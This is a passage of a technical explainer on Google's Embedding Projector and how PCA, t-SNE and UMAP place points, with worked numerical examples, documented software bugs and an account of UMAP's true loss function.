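# The Embedding Projector and the limits of reading neural networks through t-SNE, UMAP and PCA

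## Learned embeddings and the Embedding Projector

The Embedding Projector is a free program that runs in a web browser and draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Google released it in December 2016, mainly for people who train neural networks and want to look at the vectors inside them. A neural network represents a word, an image or a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and no one can see a point in that many dimensions. The program draws each vector as a dot. The user can rotate the cloud of dots, zoom in and click on any dot to see which item it represents.

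The Embedding Projector can draw the same data by several methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and shows the cloud of points from the angle at which it looks widest. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear and arrange the points so that close neighbours in the data tend to be close on the screen. Papers about neural networks often include such pictures, and readers use them to conclude, for example, that two groups are very different or that a network has learned a category. Some of these conclusions are correct, but others rest on patterns that the drawing method would produce even if they were absent from the data. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the program computes, starting with the vectors it receives.

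### From words to vectors

An embedding is the vector of numbers by which a network represents one item. *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, the program's current tutorial, trains a small network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. (TensorFlow is Google's machine learning library, and TensorBoard is its browser tool for monitoring training.) The network's first layer is a table with a row of 16 numbers for each word or word fragment, and after training these rows are the embeddings. To score a review, the network looks up the rows for its words, averages them, and passes the 16 averages through two more layers, which return a single number. The values in the table start out random, and training adjusts them after every ten reviews to make the scores more accurate. After one pass through 25,000 reviews, the network classifies 78 per cent of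 200 test reviews correctly.

Nobody decides what each of the 16 numbers stands for, and individually they usually have no meaning. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the program, contrasts the axes of an embedding with the columns in the tables that older visualisation software handled, which had clear meanings such as a gene's expression level or a person's age.

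Rotating the embeddings need not change the network's outputs, so nothing in the task favours one set of axes over another. Suppose every embedding v in the table is turned by the same rotation Q, and the next layer's matrix W is replaced by WQᵀ. Since WQᵀQv = Wv, the outputs stay exactly the same, although nearly every coordinate in the table has changed. (In two dimensions, a quarter turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3).) The same change works in the film-review network, because averaging the embeddings and then rotating gives the same result as rotating them and then averaging. However, many layers apply a function to each coordinate separately, for instance by setting all negative numbers to zero, and a rotation just before such a step does change the output. Axes at that point in a network can come to mean something, which is a good reason to keep the word "typically".

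A rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles and distances between them. If an embedding holds information about how items relate, these are the properties to examine.

### Near and far

The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points: subtract the vectors coordinate by coordinate, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine distance ignores length and compares directions only. For vectors u and v it is

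1 − (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

where u·v is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add up) and |u| is the length of u. It runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way, through 1 for vectors at right angles, to 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance can change which point counts as the nearest. Take a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). By Euclidean distance, c is closer to a than b is, at 1.41 against 5. By cosine distance, b is closer, at 0 against 0.04, because b points in the same direction as a and is just twice as long. Which one should count as the nearest neighbour depends on whether length carries information that matters to the question. If every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both measures put the neighbours in the same order.

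To find a point's nearest neighbours, a program computes the distance from that point to every other point and keeps the closest few. This requires no picture, and the number of dimensions hardly matters except for speed.

### Fewer dimensions, and PCA

Dimensionality reduction replaces each long vector with a shorter one while keeping part of the structure. For example, the University of Washington's *Dimensionality Reduction Playground* uses 5,000 greyscale pictures of clothes. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, which PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each reduce to three.

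No method can preserve everything about high-dimensional data in a flat picture. The largest number of points that can all be the same distance from one another is three in a plane, four in ordinary space and 301 in 300 dimensions. A flat picture of those 301 points has to put some pairs closer together than others, even though all the pairs are equally far apart in the data. The article *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions* groups methods by whether they favour distances, neighbourhoods or the original dimensions. It adds that one method can produce different pictures of the same data, depending on its settings.

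PCA is the easiest of the methods to follow by hand. *Principal Component Analysis*, a manual page for the Rubix ML programming library, defines PCA as keeping a chosen number of components that explain the most variance. Variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from their mean, measured only in that direction. Four points in three dimensions are enough to show the whole procedure.

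| Point | Full space | Position in the PCA view |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 1) | (4.24, 0) |
| B | (−3, −3, 1) | (−4.24, 0) |
| C | (2, −2, −1) | (0, 2.83) |
| D | (−2, 2, −1) | (0, −2.83) |

PCA first subtracts the mean from every point, though here the mean is already (0, 0, 0). The variances along the three given axes are 6.5, 6.5 and 1, for a total of 14. The first two coordinates also vary together, with a covariance (the average of their product) of (9 + 9 − 4 − 4)/4 = 2.5. The third has no covariance with either. The covariance matrix has rows (6.5, 2.5, 0), (2.5, 6.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). PCA then finds its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. These are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and PCA scales the first two to length 1. The matrix stretches the three by 9, 4 and 1, which are the variances of the points along those directions and again total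 14.

A two-dimensional view uses the first two directions and drops the third. It therefore keeps 13/14 of the variance, or 93 per cent. The last column of the table gives each point's coordinates along the two directions that remain. (A mirror image of this picture would be equally correct, since an axis may point either way.)

The missing 7 per cent affects some pairs more than others. A and B are 8.49 apart both in the full space and on the screen, while the distance between A and C shrinks from 5.48 to 5.10. Another point at (3, 3, −1), projected into the same view, would land exactly on top of A, although the two are 2 apart in the full space. In any PCA view, dropping perpendicular directions can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. Two dots far apart in the view, measured at the scale of the data, therefore represent vectors at least that far apart, but two dots close together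 may represent vectors that differ greatly in the dropped directions.

How much a PCA view hides depends on the share of variance it keeps. The 93 per cent figure comes from a toy example. If the variance of a 300-dimensional embedding were the same in every direction, the best two-dimensional view would keep 2/300 of it, less than 1 per cent. Real embeddings fall somewhere between these two figures, so a PCA picture is hard to judge without knowing the share of variance it keeps.

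### The tool of 2016

Daniel Smilkov, Nikhil Thorat, Charles Nicholson, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Google Brain, then one of Google's machine learning research groups, wrote the November 2016 paper with Emily Reif of Brown University. They informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and looked at how people used the company's existing internal tools. They do not report how many people they spoke to, so the findings give only a rough idea of demand at one company. The same three wishes kept coming up, though, and the design follows them closely.

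Many users wanted to inspect the neighbours of a single point. In the paper's example, an engineer building an embedding of songs for a recommendation system would like to see "Whole Lotta Love" near "Stairway to Heaven", and would worry if "Let It Go" from *Frozen* turned up there. People came to trust an algorithm through checks like this. Several users wanted to see the large clusters and the overall geometry of the points. Researchers were also curious about directions in the space. Earlier work on word embeddings had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives something like a "female" direction, and Smilkov and colleagues knew of no tool that helped people look for more of them.

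The public release came on 7 December 2016. In *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector*, Smilkov (2016) announced that the code would be open as part of TensorFlow and that a standalone website would let people view their own data without installing anything. Smilkov recommends PCA for examining the internal structure of the data, t-SNE for local neighbourhoods and clusters, and custom projections for meaningful directions.

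Smilkov and colleagues had claimed more for t-SNE in the paper. They wrote that, because it often preserves some local structure, it supports both inspecting neighbours and the task that covers clusters and global geometry. Preserving local structure is not enough for the second task, because a method can get every small neighbourhood right and still place the neighbourhoods anywhere. A later TensorFlow guide, *TensorBoard: Embedding Visualization*, recommends t-SNE for neighbourhoods and clusters, omits global geometry, and adds that t-SNE plots can be "mysterious or misleading". It also links to an article on using t-SNE effectively, which Wattenberg and Viégas published with Ian Johnson in the online journal Distill, also in 2016. The link is still in the t-SNE panel.

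### What the program computes

The user loads a plain text file of vectors or the saved state of a TensorFlow network, and can add a second file of labels. *TensorBoard: Embedding Visualization* explains that the vectors and labels share no key, and the program assumes that their rows are in the same order. A label file with several columns must start with a header line, but a single-column file must not. Adding a header to a single-column file shifts every label by one row, which puts the wrong name on each dot without making the picture look less tidy. The film-review tutorial similarly has to discard the first row of its table, which stands for unknown words and has no entry in the label file.

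The program opens with a three-dimensional PCA view. It computes the top ten principal components, and the user can choose any two or three of them as axes from menus, which gives 45 possible two-dimensional views and 120 three-dimensional ones. None of these views shows variation that lies only along the eleventh or later components.

In three dimensions, the program conveys depth by drawing nearer dots larger, fading distant ones into fog, and slowly rotating the cloud when the view opens. A dot's size therefore reflects its distance from the virtual camera, not a property of the item. Flat labels that always face the viewer can appear beside the dots, and if the items are images, the images themselves can serve as labels.

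The Embedding Projector runs t-SNE in the user's browser and shows the layout at every step, so the user can watch clusters form and stop early. *Realtime tSNE Visualizations with TensorFlow.js* (Pezzotti, 2018) notes that the amount of computation t-SNE requires limits it to relatively small datasets.

The new idea was the custom projection, in which the user defines an axis by typing two searches. The program computes the centroid, or mean vector, of the points whose labels match each search. The difference d between the two centroids becomes the axis, and a point v takes the position v·d/|d| along it. If each search matches a single word, d is the difference of two embeddings. Smilkov illustrates formal against casual tone with the 100 nearest neighbours of "See attachments." in a collection of 35,000 phrases from emails, with "yes" to the right and "yeah" to the left. *TensorBoard: Embedding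 Visualization* plots the 100 nearest neighbours of "politics" along an axis from "worst" to "best". The words "ideas", "science" and "journalism" end up on one side, and "crisis", "violence" and "conflict" on the other. The vertical axis in that picture is random, so height has no meaning. The program will draw an axis for any two searches, whether or not the difference between them holds for other words, and a few well-placed examples cannot establish that it does.

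A user who finds an interesting group can isolate it and run PCA or t-SNE on those points alone, which computes a new projection rather than enlarging the old one. In the toy example, the points (3, 3, 1) and (3, 3, −1) coincided. They differ only in the third coordinate, so when a user isolates them, that coordinate becomes the first principal component and the two dots separate. Isolating points is the program's best way to reveal what a global PCA view hides. Because the axes are new, positions before and after isolation are not comparable.

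Bookmarks save the state of the program, including the computed coordinates, in a small file that other people can open and step through. Saving the coordinates matters for t-SNE because a fresh run can produce a different layout, and two colleagues might then discuss different pictures. A bookmark preserves only one layout, so it does not show whether another run would have produced the same groups.

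Two later additions changed what the program can draw. The first, described in *Interactive supervision with TensorBoard* (Luus, 2017), is a set of tools that Luus and others at IBM Research built so that people could label data inside the Projector. The user selects a cluster and types a name for it, and t-SNE then pulls points with the same label towards each other, which leaves more room on the screen for unlabelled points. Luus tried the tools on about 2,000 images of handwritten letters and on radio signals from the SETI Institute's telescope array, where the aim was to sort human interference into kinds. He found them helpful but conceded that labelling remained "a painful task". With supervision on, a tight cluster partly reflects the user's own labels, so it cannot serve as evidence that the network separates those classes.

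The second addition was UMAP, which appeared in 2018, after the original paper. TensorBoard's release notes list it as a new feature in version 1.14.0, dated 14 June 2019, and credit the contributor cannoneyed. UMAP builds a weighted graph of nearest neighbours and lays it out in a few dimensions.

### Which points, and how many dimensions

The three main methods may not use the data exactly as the user supplied them. As of September 2026, the UMAP and t-SNE panels in TensorFlow's live interface both carried a notice that the program would sample the data down to a certain number of points for faster results. The PCA panel carried the notice "PCA is approximate."

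Sampling is harmless for a group of thousands of points, but it can remove a small group entirely. If the sample takes one point in ten, a group of 20 keeps two points on average and has about a one-in-eight chance of keeping none. The absence of a rare category from a t-SNE view of a large dataset is therefore weak evidence that the category has no distinct region in the embedding.

In July 2019, Smilkov replied to a GitHub complaint, preserved in Lightrun's *Tensorboard Projector*, by explaining that the Projector reduces high-dimensional data to 200 dimensions, chosen at random, to make projections fast, and that this could lose information. The reduction affects an embedding with 300 numbers per word but not one with 16. If the program uses random directions from a normal distribution, as is standard, squared distances are right on average, with a typical error of √(2/200), or 10 per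 cent. Large differences in distance remain clear despite an error of that size, but the order of two neighbours may change if their distances differ by only a few per cent.

### The neighbour list

Clicking on a dot highlights its nearest neighbours and lists them with their distances. It matters a great deal whether the program finds these neighbours among the vectors or among the dots, and according to nearly all the documentation it uses the vectors. The list in TensorFlow's interface is headed "Nearest points in the original space". Luus wrote in 2017 that users could previously select neighbourhoods only by cosine or Euclidean distance in the high-dimensional input space, and that his team had added distances in the PCA and t-SNE views as further options. TensorFlow's own tutorial, however, describes the highlighted words as neighbours in "the embedding (low-dimensional) space". That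 may mean the 16-dimensional table, which is low-dimensional compared with a vocabulary of thousands, but a beginner could easily take it to mean the screen.

So the list describes the vectors, unless someone has switched it to another space. The distances it shows may be unreliable. In the 2019 complaint, a user had computed cosine distances with standard software and found that the Projector's were "not even close". The user asked whether the program was reducing the dimensions and the heading was wrong. Smilkov said the reduction to 200 dimensions was one possible cause. He did not say whether the list uses the reduced vectors, and it may not, since he gave their purpose as speeding up projections.

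His other suggestion was to turn off a checkbox named "Sphereize data", which shifts all points and then scales every vector to length 1. Smilkov added that this changes the distances but should not affect the ranking of the neighbours. The shift can in fact change the ranking, though the scaling alone does not. If the shift subtracts the mean of all points, as is usual, it reverses the ranking for the three vectors from before, a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), whose mean is (4.33, 5). Before the shift, b was the nearest neighbour of a by cosine distance, at 0 against 0.04 for c. Afterwards b is at 1.91, almost opposite to a, and c is at 0.28. The effect will be much milder with thousands of words spread around a mean close to zero, but ticking the box may still change which neighbours are listed.

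Anyone who needs exact distances can compute them from the embedding file in a few lines of code. For a first look, the nearest-neighbor list is still the most trustworthy part of the display, because it does not depend on the layout.

### How a list and a picture come apart

The list needs only the distances from one point, while a t-SNE or UMAP layout needs the nearest neighbours of every point. With 10,000 points, the full table of pairs has 100 million entries, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. TensorBoard processes the table in blocks because, according to a comment in its code, overloading the graphics card could freeze the whole computer's display. The release notes for version 2.5 record an error in the neighbour search that "caused projections to be incorrect". Version 2.6 included another fix to the same search and, "by extension", to t-SNE and UMAP. A layout from an older version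 may therefore contain errors that the theory of t-SNE would not predict, so it is safest to make it again.

A third fault is that the search computes cosine distance as 1 minus the dot product, which is correct only for vectors of length 1. A proposed correction, GitHub's *Embedding Projector: fix knn for non-normalized vectors*, identifies this as the cause of two reported errors. The search also discards negative results, so it can reject similar vectors and keep dissimilar ones. For a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8), the dot product is 50 and the supposed distance is −49, so the search discards b. It also discards c, whose supposed distance is −23. A fourth vector, (−1, 1), is at an angle of about 82 degrees to a, but its dot product with a is 1 and its supposed distance is 0, so it is the only neighbour left. "Sphereize data" prevents this by scaling every vector to length 1. A user who follows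 Smilkov's advice and turns it off to get true distances in the list could spoil the layout in any version without the correction. The release notes through the 2.16 series do not list that correction by its number. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before loading them avoids the problem and leaves every cosine distance unchanged.

The list and the picture would differ even if the program had no faults. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances among a few hundred points, as the example of the 301 equidistant points shows, so some listed neighbours must appear far away and some unlisted points must appear close by. The list and the picture may also use different measures. A list by cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors, while a PCA view of the same vectors, without the scaling, reflects them. If the layout uses a sample and the list does not, a listed neighbour may have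 no dot. If the user paused a t-SNE run early, the picture shows an arrangement that was still changing.

People encounter this in other software too. In the forum thread *Distance doesn't correspond to projected points*, a user of Weaviate, a database for embeddings, complained that the distances in his results were unrelated to the points in his plot. This was partly because the plot showed the stored items but not the query, and he had been measuring from the origin, where he assumed the query was.

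When list and picture differ about who is close to whom, the list deserves the benefit of the doubt.

### The Projector in 2026

The Embedding Projector still runs, and people still repair it. The standalone site was up in September 2026, and TensorFlow's website still carried the tutorial in August. In March, a page from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) showed a copy running on its linguists' server. These facts don't show how many people use it. The team that made it no longer uses its old name and is now part of People + AI Research, another Google team, according to its former home page, Google's *Big Picture Group*. The source code is in the TensorBoard repository.

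Since UMAP was added, development has been mostly maintenance. According to TensorBoard's release notes, version 2.12 fixed a "long standing breakage" of the Projector's standalone version. Versions 2.13 and 2.14 added several improvements, including working controls for t-SNE's settings and a fix for bookmarks. Nearly all of these are credited in the notes to one contributor, alicialics. TensorBoard.dev, a service for sharing TensorBoard results, has closed, and anyone who wants to share a Projector view publicly must put the data files on a public web page themselves.

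Newer products have taken over that last part. Weights & Biases, whose software keeps records of machine-learning experiments, has a tool that is also called *Embedding projector*. Users log embeddings along with the rest of an experiment and plot them in two dimensions by PCA, UMAP or t-SNE, so the picture stays with the record of the run that produced it. Atlas, from the company Nomic, hosts the data and the map together. Users share a map with a button that saves the current view, colouring and selection, and they can decide who in an organisation may see or edit each map. Both products make pictures easier to produce and share, using the same family of methods.

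UMAP builds a graph of nearest neighbours in the full space before it draws anything, but most users never look at that graph. In *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science*, Chau, Ren and colleagues at Apple run standard graph algorithms directly on it, before the reduction to two dimensions introduces distortion. Users can then answer questions about neighbours from the graph itself, and the picture becomes one way of looking at it.

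## How t-SNE and UMAP place points

t-SNE and UMAP both start by giving each pair of points an affinity, a number for how strongly they count as neighbours in the full space. In UMAP, these affinities make up the neighbour graph. Both methods then place the dots in a starting arrangement, compute a second set of affinities from the distances between dots, and move the dots in many small steps to bring the second set closer to the first. Each dot's position therefore depends on the positions of all the other dots, whereas PCA applies a formula to each vector separately.

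The two methods differ in how they compute the affinities and how they score a mismatch. These two choices determine much of what a viewer sees, including how tight the clusters are and how much empty space lies between them.

### From distances to probabilities

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. Their paper, which the journal Computo has re-set as *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), improves on an earlier method called SNE. For each point i, both methods convert the distances to all other points into probabilities:

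p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the vector of point i, and the sum runs over every point k except i. The numerator is the height of a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on i, and the width σᵢ sets how quickly the curve falls off. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and its Gaussian has a width of 1, the three heights are exp(−0.5) = 0.607, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4.5) = 0.011. Dividing each height by their total, 0.753, gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The third neighbour is three times as far away as the first, but its probability is about 55 times smaller.

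Since the nearest point dominates, the effective number of neighbours in this example is well below three. Perplexity measures that number:

perplexity = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. If ten neighbours have equal probabilities and all other points have none, the perplexity is exactly 10. In the example, H is 0.79, so the perplexity is about 1.7.

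The user sets the perplexity. For each point, the program tries a width, computes the resulting perplexity, and widens or narrows the curve until the perplexity matches the user's setting. In the example, a perplexity of 2 requires a width of about 1.16, which raises the third neighbour's share from 1.5 to 3.6 per cent. The perplexity cannot exceed 3 in this case, because there are only three neighbours. Since the program searches separately for each point, points in dense regions get narrow curves and points in sparse regions get wide ones.

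This search removes all information about absolute scale. Suppose the three neighbours move to distances 10, 20 and 30. If the width stayed at 1, the nearest neighbour would take practically all the probability and the perplexity would drop to 1. The search responds by widening the curve to 10. Each distance divided by the width is then the same as before, and so are the probabilities: 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A tight group of points and a copy of it ten times as wide give t-SNE the same numbers to work with. (Adding a constant to every squared distance changes nothing either, because it cancels in the fraction.)

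Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend a perplexity between 5 and 50 and describe the results as fairly robust within that range. Most current programs use 30 by default. Böhm, Berens and Kobak explain in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) that these programs save time by computing probabilities only for each point's nearest neighbours and setting the rest to zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity, or 90 with the default setting.

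The probabilities are not yet symmetric. An isolated point assigns a high probability to its nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may have dozens of closer points and assign almost nothing in return. To get one affinity per pair, t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

All the affinities together now add up to 1. The averaging also ensures that outliers affect the score. If the program used a single width for the whole dataset, every affinity of an outlier would be tiny, and moving its dot would hardly change the score. With the average, each point's affinities add up to at least 1/(2n), however isolated the point is.

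### The crowding problem

SNE also used a Gaussian for distances on the screen, and its points tended to bunch up in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton attributed this to a lack of room on the screen, which they called the crowding problem.

In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. If data fill the space around a point evenly, then for every neighbour within distance 1 there are 1,023 points at distances between 1 and 2. On the screen, the ring between radius 1 and radius 2 has only three times the area of the disc inside it. So if the close neighbours sit at the right distance, most of the moderately distant points must sit much too far away. In SNE, each of these misplaced points adds a slight inward pull, and the combined pull of so many squeezes the dots towards the centre and closes the gaps between clusters.

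t-SNE gets round the shortage by using a different curve on the screen. For two dots at distance d, the unscaled affinity is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d²)

and the affinity itself is qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where Z is the sum of w over all pairs. This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly at large distances. The table compares it with SNE's curve, exp(−d²), by the distance at which each drops to a given fraction of its peak.

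| Fraction of the peak | Distance with SNE's Gaussian | Distance with t-SNE's heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1.52 | 3 |
| 1/100 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

Close pairs end up at nearly the same distance with either curve, but t-SNE's curve lets moderately distant pairs move several times further apart without penalty. This makes room for the crowded points. It also creates part of the empty space in a t-SNE picture, since a gap of 2 in SNE can become a gap of nearly 10.

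Van der Maaten and Hinton report that t-SNE almost perfectly separated the ten digits in 6,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Sammon mapping, an older method that tries to preserve distances, produced a ball in which only three digits stood somewhat apart. t-SNE placed the dots without using the digit labels, which only determined the dots' colours.

### What a bad layout costs

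t-SNE scores a layout by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

It equals 0 if the two sets match exactly and is positive otherwise. Since the affinities pᵢⱼ are fixed and add up to 1, the formula can be rearranged to

C = constant − Σ pᵢⱼ ln wᵢⱼ + ln Z

The middle term depends only on pairs that are neighbours in the full space, because pᵢⱼ is practically zero for all others. The positions of two points that aren't neighbours affect the loss only through Z.

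This form can be used to compare two kinds of error. A missing neighbour is a pair that is close in the full space but far apart on the screen, and a false neighbour is the reverse. Suppose the perplexity is 30 and each point shares its probability equally among 30 neighbours, so that a neighbouring pair has an affinity of 1/(30n). If the layout moves the two points from the same spot to a distance of 10, −ln w rises from 0 to ln 101, or 4.6, and the middle term grows by 4.6/(30n) = 0.154/n. Z also falls by almost 1. Böhm and colleagues found that Z ended up between 50n and 120n on nine datasets, and with Z = 100n this fall lowers the loss by about 0.01/n. The missing neighbour therefore raises the loss by about 0.144/n overall.

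Now suppose two non-neighbours move from far apart to the same spot. Their affinity is zero, so the middle term does not change. Z grows by about 1, which raises the loss by 0.01/n. Under these assumptions, a missing neighbour raises the loss about fourteen times as much as a false one, so t-SNE will produce many false neighbours to avoid a few missing ones.

The penalty for placing two non-neighbours close together is small, but non-neighbouring pairs far outnumber neighbouring ones. Among 10,000 points with 30 neighbours each, they make up more than 99 per cent of all pairs. Their small penalties add up, and without them the best layout would put every dot in the same place.

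For some data, the layout with the best score puts all or nearly all of the points in one place. If all points are the same distance from one another, like the 301 points in 300 dimensions described earlier, all the affinities are equal, and a perfect match requires equal distances on the screen. More than three dots in a plane can be equally far apart only if every distance is zero, and *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves that the optimum is a single spot. The points also collapse to a single spot if the user sets the perplexity to n − 1 or higher, because all the probabilities become equal. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the paper proves that the optimum puts nearly all of them in a tiny region, assuming one fixed width for all points. These proofs concern the lowest possible score, and a real run may stop at a worse score with a more informative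 picture, but a good score does not guarantee that the picture is informative.

### Attraction, repulsion and early exaggeration

To improve a layout, t-SNE computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which moving a dot would raise the score fastest, and moves the dot the other way. For the dot at yᵢ the gradient is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs between the dots. If a pair's affinity in the full space is greater than its affinity on the screen, the spring pulls the two dots together. If it is smaller, the spring pushes them apart. Multiplying out the bracket separates the two effects:

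4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − 4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

The first sum is an attraction that pulls a point only toward its neighbours in the full space. The second is a repulsion that pushes it away from every other dot on the screen, and it depends only on the current layout, not on the data.

Attraction weakens when neighbours are far apart. Its strength is pᵢⱼ · d/(1 + d²), which is 0.5pᵢⱼ at a distance of 1 but only 0.1pᵢⱼ at a distance of 10. A dot that lands far from its neighbours moves back slowly, and other clusters may be in the way.

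Early exaggeration makes such moves easier. During the first steps, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, which strengthens attraction and leaves repulsion unchanged. The clusters shrink into tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past one another into a better arrangement. The program then drops the constant and the clumps expand. The original paper used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, while current programs typically use 12 for the first 250.

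Early exaggeration, like the starting positions, affects which of many possible final layouts t-SNE reaches, but it does not change the score that t-SNE finally minimises. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the layout at the end of early exaggeration differed significantly from the final one, with tighter clusters but less structure inside them. If someone stops t-SNE early in a browser, the clusters they see may be tight because of exaggeration.

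### UMAP's graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP from Riemannian geometry and algebraic topology, but the computation itself is much simpler. They advise readers without a background in those fields to skip the derivation.

The program first finds the k nearest neighbours of every point, where k is a setting with a default of 15. It uses an approximate search, which the authors consider accurate enough given the much larger errors that any reduction to two dimensions introduces. The link from point i to its neighbour j gets the weight

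v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them in the full space and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. All points outside the k nearest get a weight of 0. Subtracting ρᵢ means that the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, so every point has at least one link at full strength. The program then searches for the σᵢ at which the k weights add up to log₂ k, a target that the authors chose by experiment.

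For the three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, with k = 3, the weights must add up to log₂ 3 = 1.58. The search gives σᵢ = 1.13 and weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Multiplying all the distances by ten multiplies σᵢ by ten and leaves the weights unchanged, so UMAP discards absolute scale, as t-SNE does, although it sets the widths by a different rule.

The two weights of a pair can differ, and UMAP combines them by

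vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) v(i|j)

UMAP combines the two weights as if they were the probabilities of independent events, giving the probability that at least one occurs. Weights of 0.41 and 0.17 combine to 0.51. If only one point is among the other's neighbours, the link keeps its full weight, whereas t-SNE's average would halve it.

On the screen, UMAP uses a curve with two adjustable numbers:

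wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a·d²ᵇ)

With a = b = 1, this is t-SNE's curve. The user normally chooses a minimum distance, and the program then finds the a and b that best match a curve that stays at 1 up to that distance and then decays exponentially. McInnes and colleagues give default values of 1.929 and 0.7915, while Böhm and colleagues, who used a later version, give about 1.6 and 0.9. The difference matters little, since setting both numbers to 1 did not strongly affect Böhm and colleagues' pictures.

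Users most often change two settings, the neighbour count and the minimum distance. A small neighbour count captures fine detail but tends to break the data into many small pieces, while a large one captures broad structure and averages out the detail. McInnes and colleagues illustrate the risk of small values with points scattered at random through a cube, where a low count produced structure that was not in the data. The minimum distance, which they call "essentially aesthetic", affects only how tightly dots can pack on the screen, so a picture with denser clumps may simply have a lower minimum distance.

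### UMAP's objective on paper

McInnes and colleagues score a layout by its cross-entropy:

C = Σ [ vᵢⱼ ln(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) ln((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ)) ]

Each pair contributes separately because there is no sum Z over all pairs. The first part grows when linked points are far apart, and the second grows when unlinked points are close together.

This formula treats the two kinds of error much more equally than t-SNE does. With a = b = 1, a pair with a link of weight 1 adds ln 101 = 4.6 to the loss if its dots are 10 apart. An unlinked pair adds the same amount if its dots are 0.1 apart. From the formula alone, one would expect UMAP to penalise false neighbours much more heavily than t-SNE does.

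Computing the second part in full would mean going through every pair of points, which takes too long for large datasets, so UMAP uses a shortcut called negative sampling. It picks links at random, with stronger links more likely to be picked, and pulls the two dots of each link together. After each pull, it draws a few other points at random, five by default, and pushes one of the two dots away from them. It assumes these points are not linked to that dot, which is nearly always correct in a large dataset. The run normally starts from a layout computed from the graph, and the steps shrink to zero by the end.

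The shortcut made UMAP fast. In the UMAP paper's 2018 tests on a laptop, UMAP took 87 seconds to process the 70,000 MNIST images, while a widely used version of t-SNE took 1,450 seconds. Faster versions of t-SNE have since closed most of that gap, and Böhm and colleagues describe the running times of modern implementations as comparable. The shortcut also had a second effect that the UMAP paper does not mention.

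### The objective UMAP really optimises

Negative sampling pushes unlinked points apart far less often than the formula requires. In one pass through the data, UMAP pulls a linked pair together 2vᵢⱼ times on average, since it can draw the link from either end. It draws each point's links about log₂ k times in total, and each time it also draws m random points out of n, so it pushes a given unlinked pair apart about 2m log₂ k / n times. Relative to attraction, repulsion has a weight of m log₂ k / n instead of the formula's 1. For MNIST, with k = 15, m = 5 and n = 70,000, this weight is 0.00028.

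Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the objective that the sampling procedure minimises on average. The attraction term is as published, but the factor 1 − vᵢⱼ in front of the repulsion becomes

(dᵢ + dⱼ) m / 2n

where dᵢ is the total weight of point i's links. (This assumes that the randomly drawn points move too, which the standard program leaves out. Damrich and Hamprecht found that including it made no qualitative difference.) On a dataset of cells from the roundworm *C. elegans*, the published factor averages 0.9999, while the actual one is at most 0.0043. The derived objective matched the loss they logged during the run almost perfectly. The published objective rose during much of the same run, so UMAP was moving away from its stated goal.

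Their simplest test involved no reduction of dimensions. They scattered 1,000 points evenly over a flat ring and asked UMAP for a two-dimensional layout, using the original positions as the starting point, so UMAP could have left every point in place. After 10,000 passes, the ring had shrunk almost to a thin circle. By the published objective, this layout scored about 70,000, worse than the 63,000 for a layout with all the points infinitely far apart. UMAP distorted the roundworm data in a similar way. A group of cells that spread in two directions in a PCA view appeared in UMAP as nearly a line.

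The reduced repulsion also explains why the ring collapses. For each pair, the derived objective is lowest when the affinity on the screen equals

vᵢⱼ / (vᵢⱼ + r)

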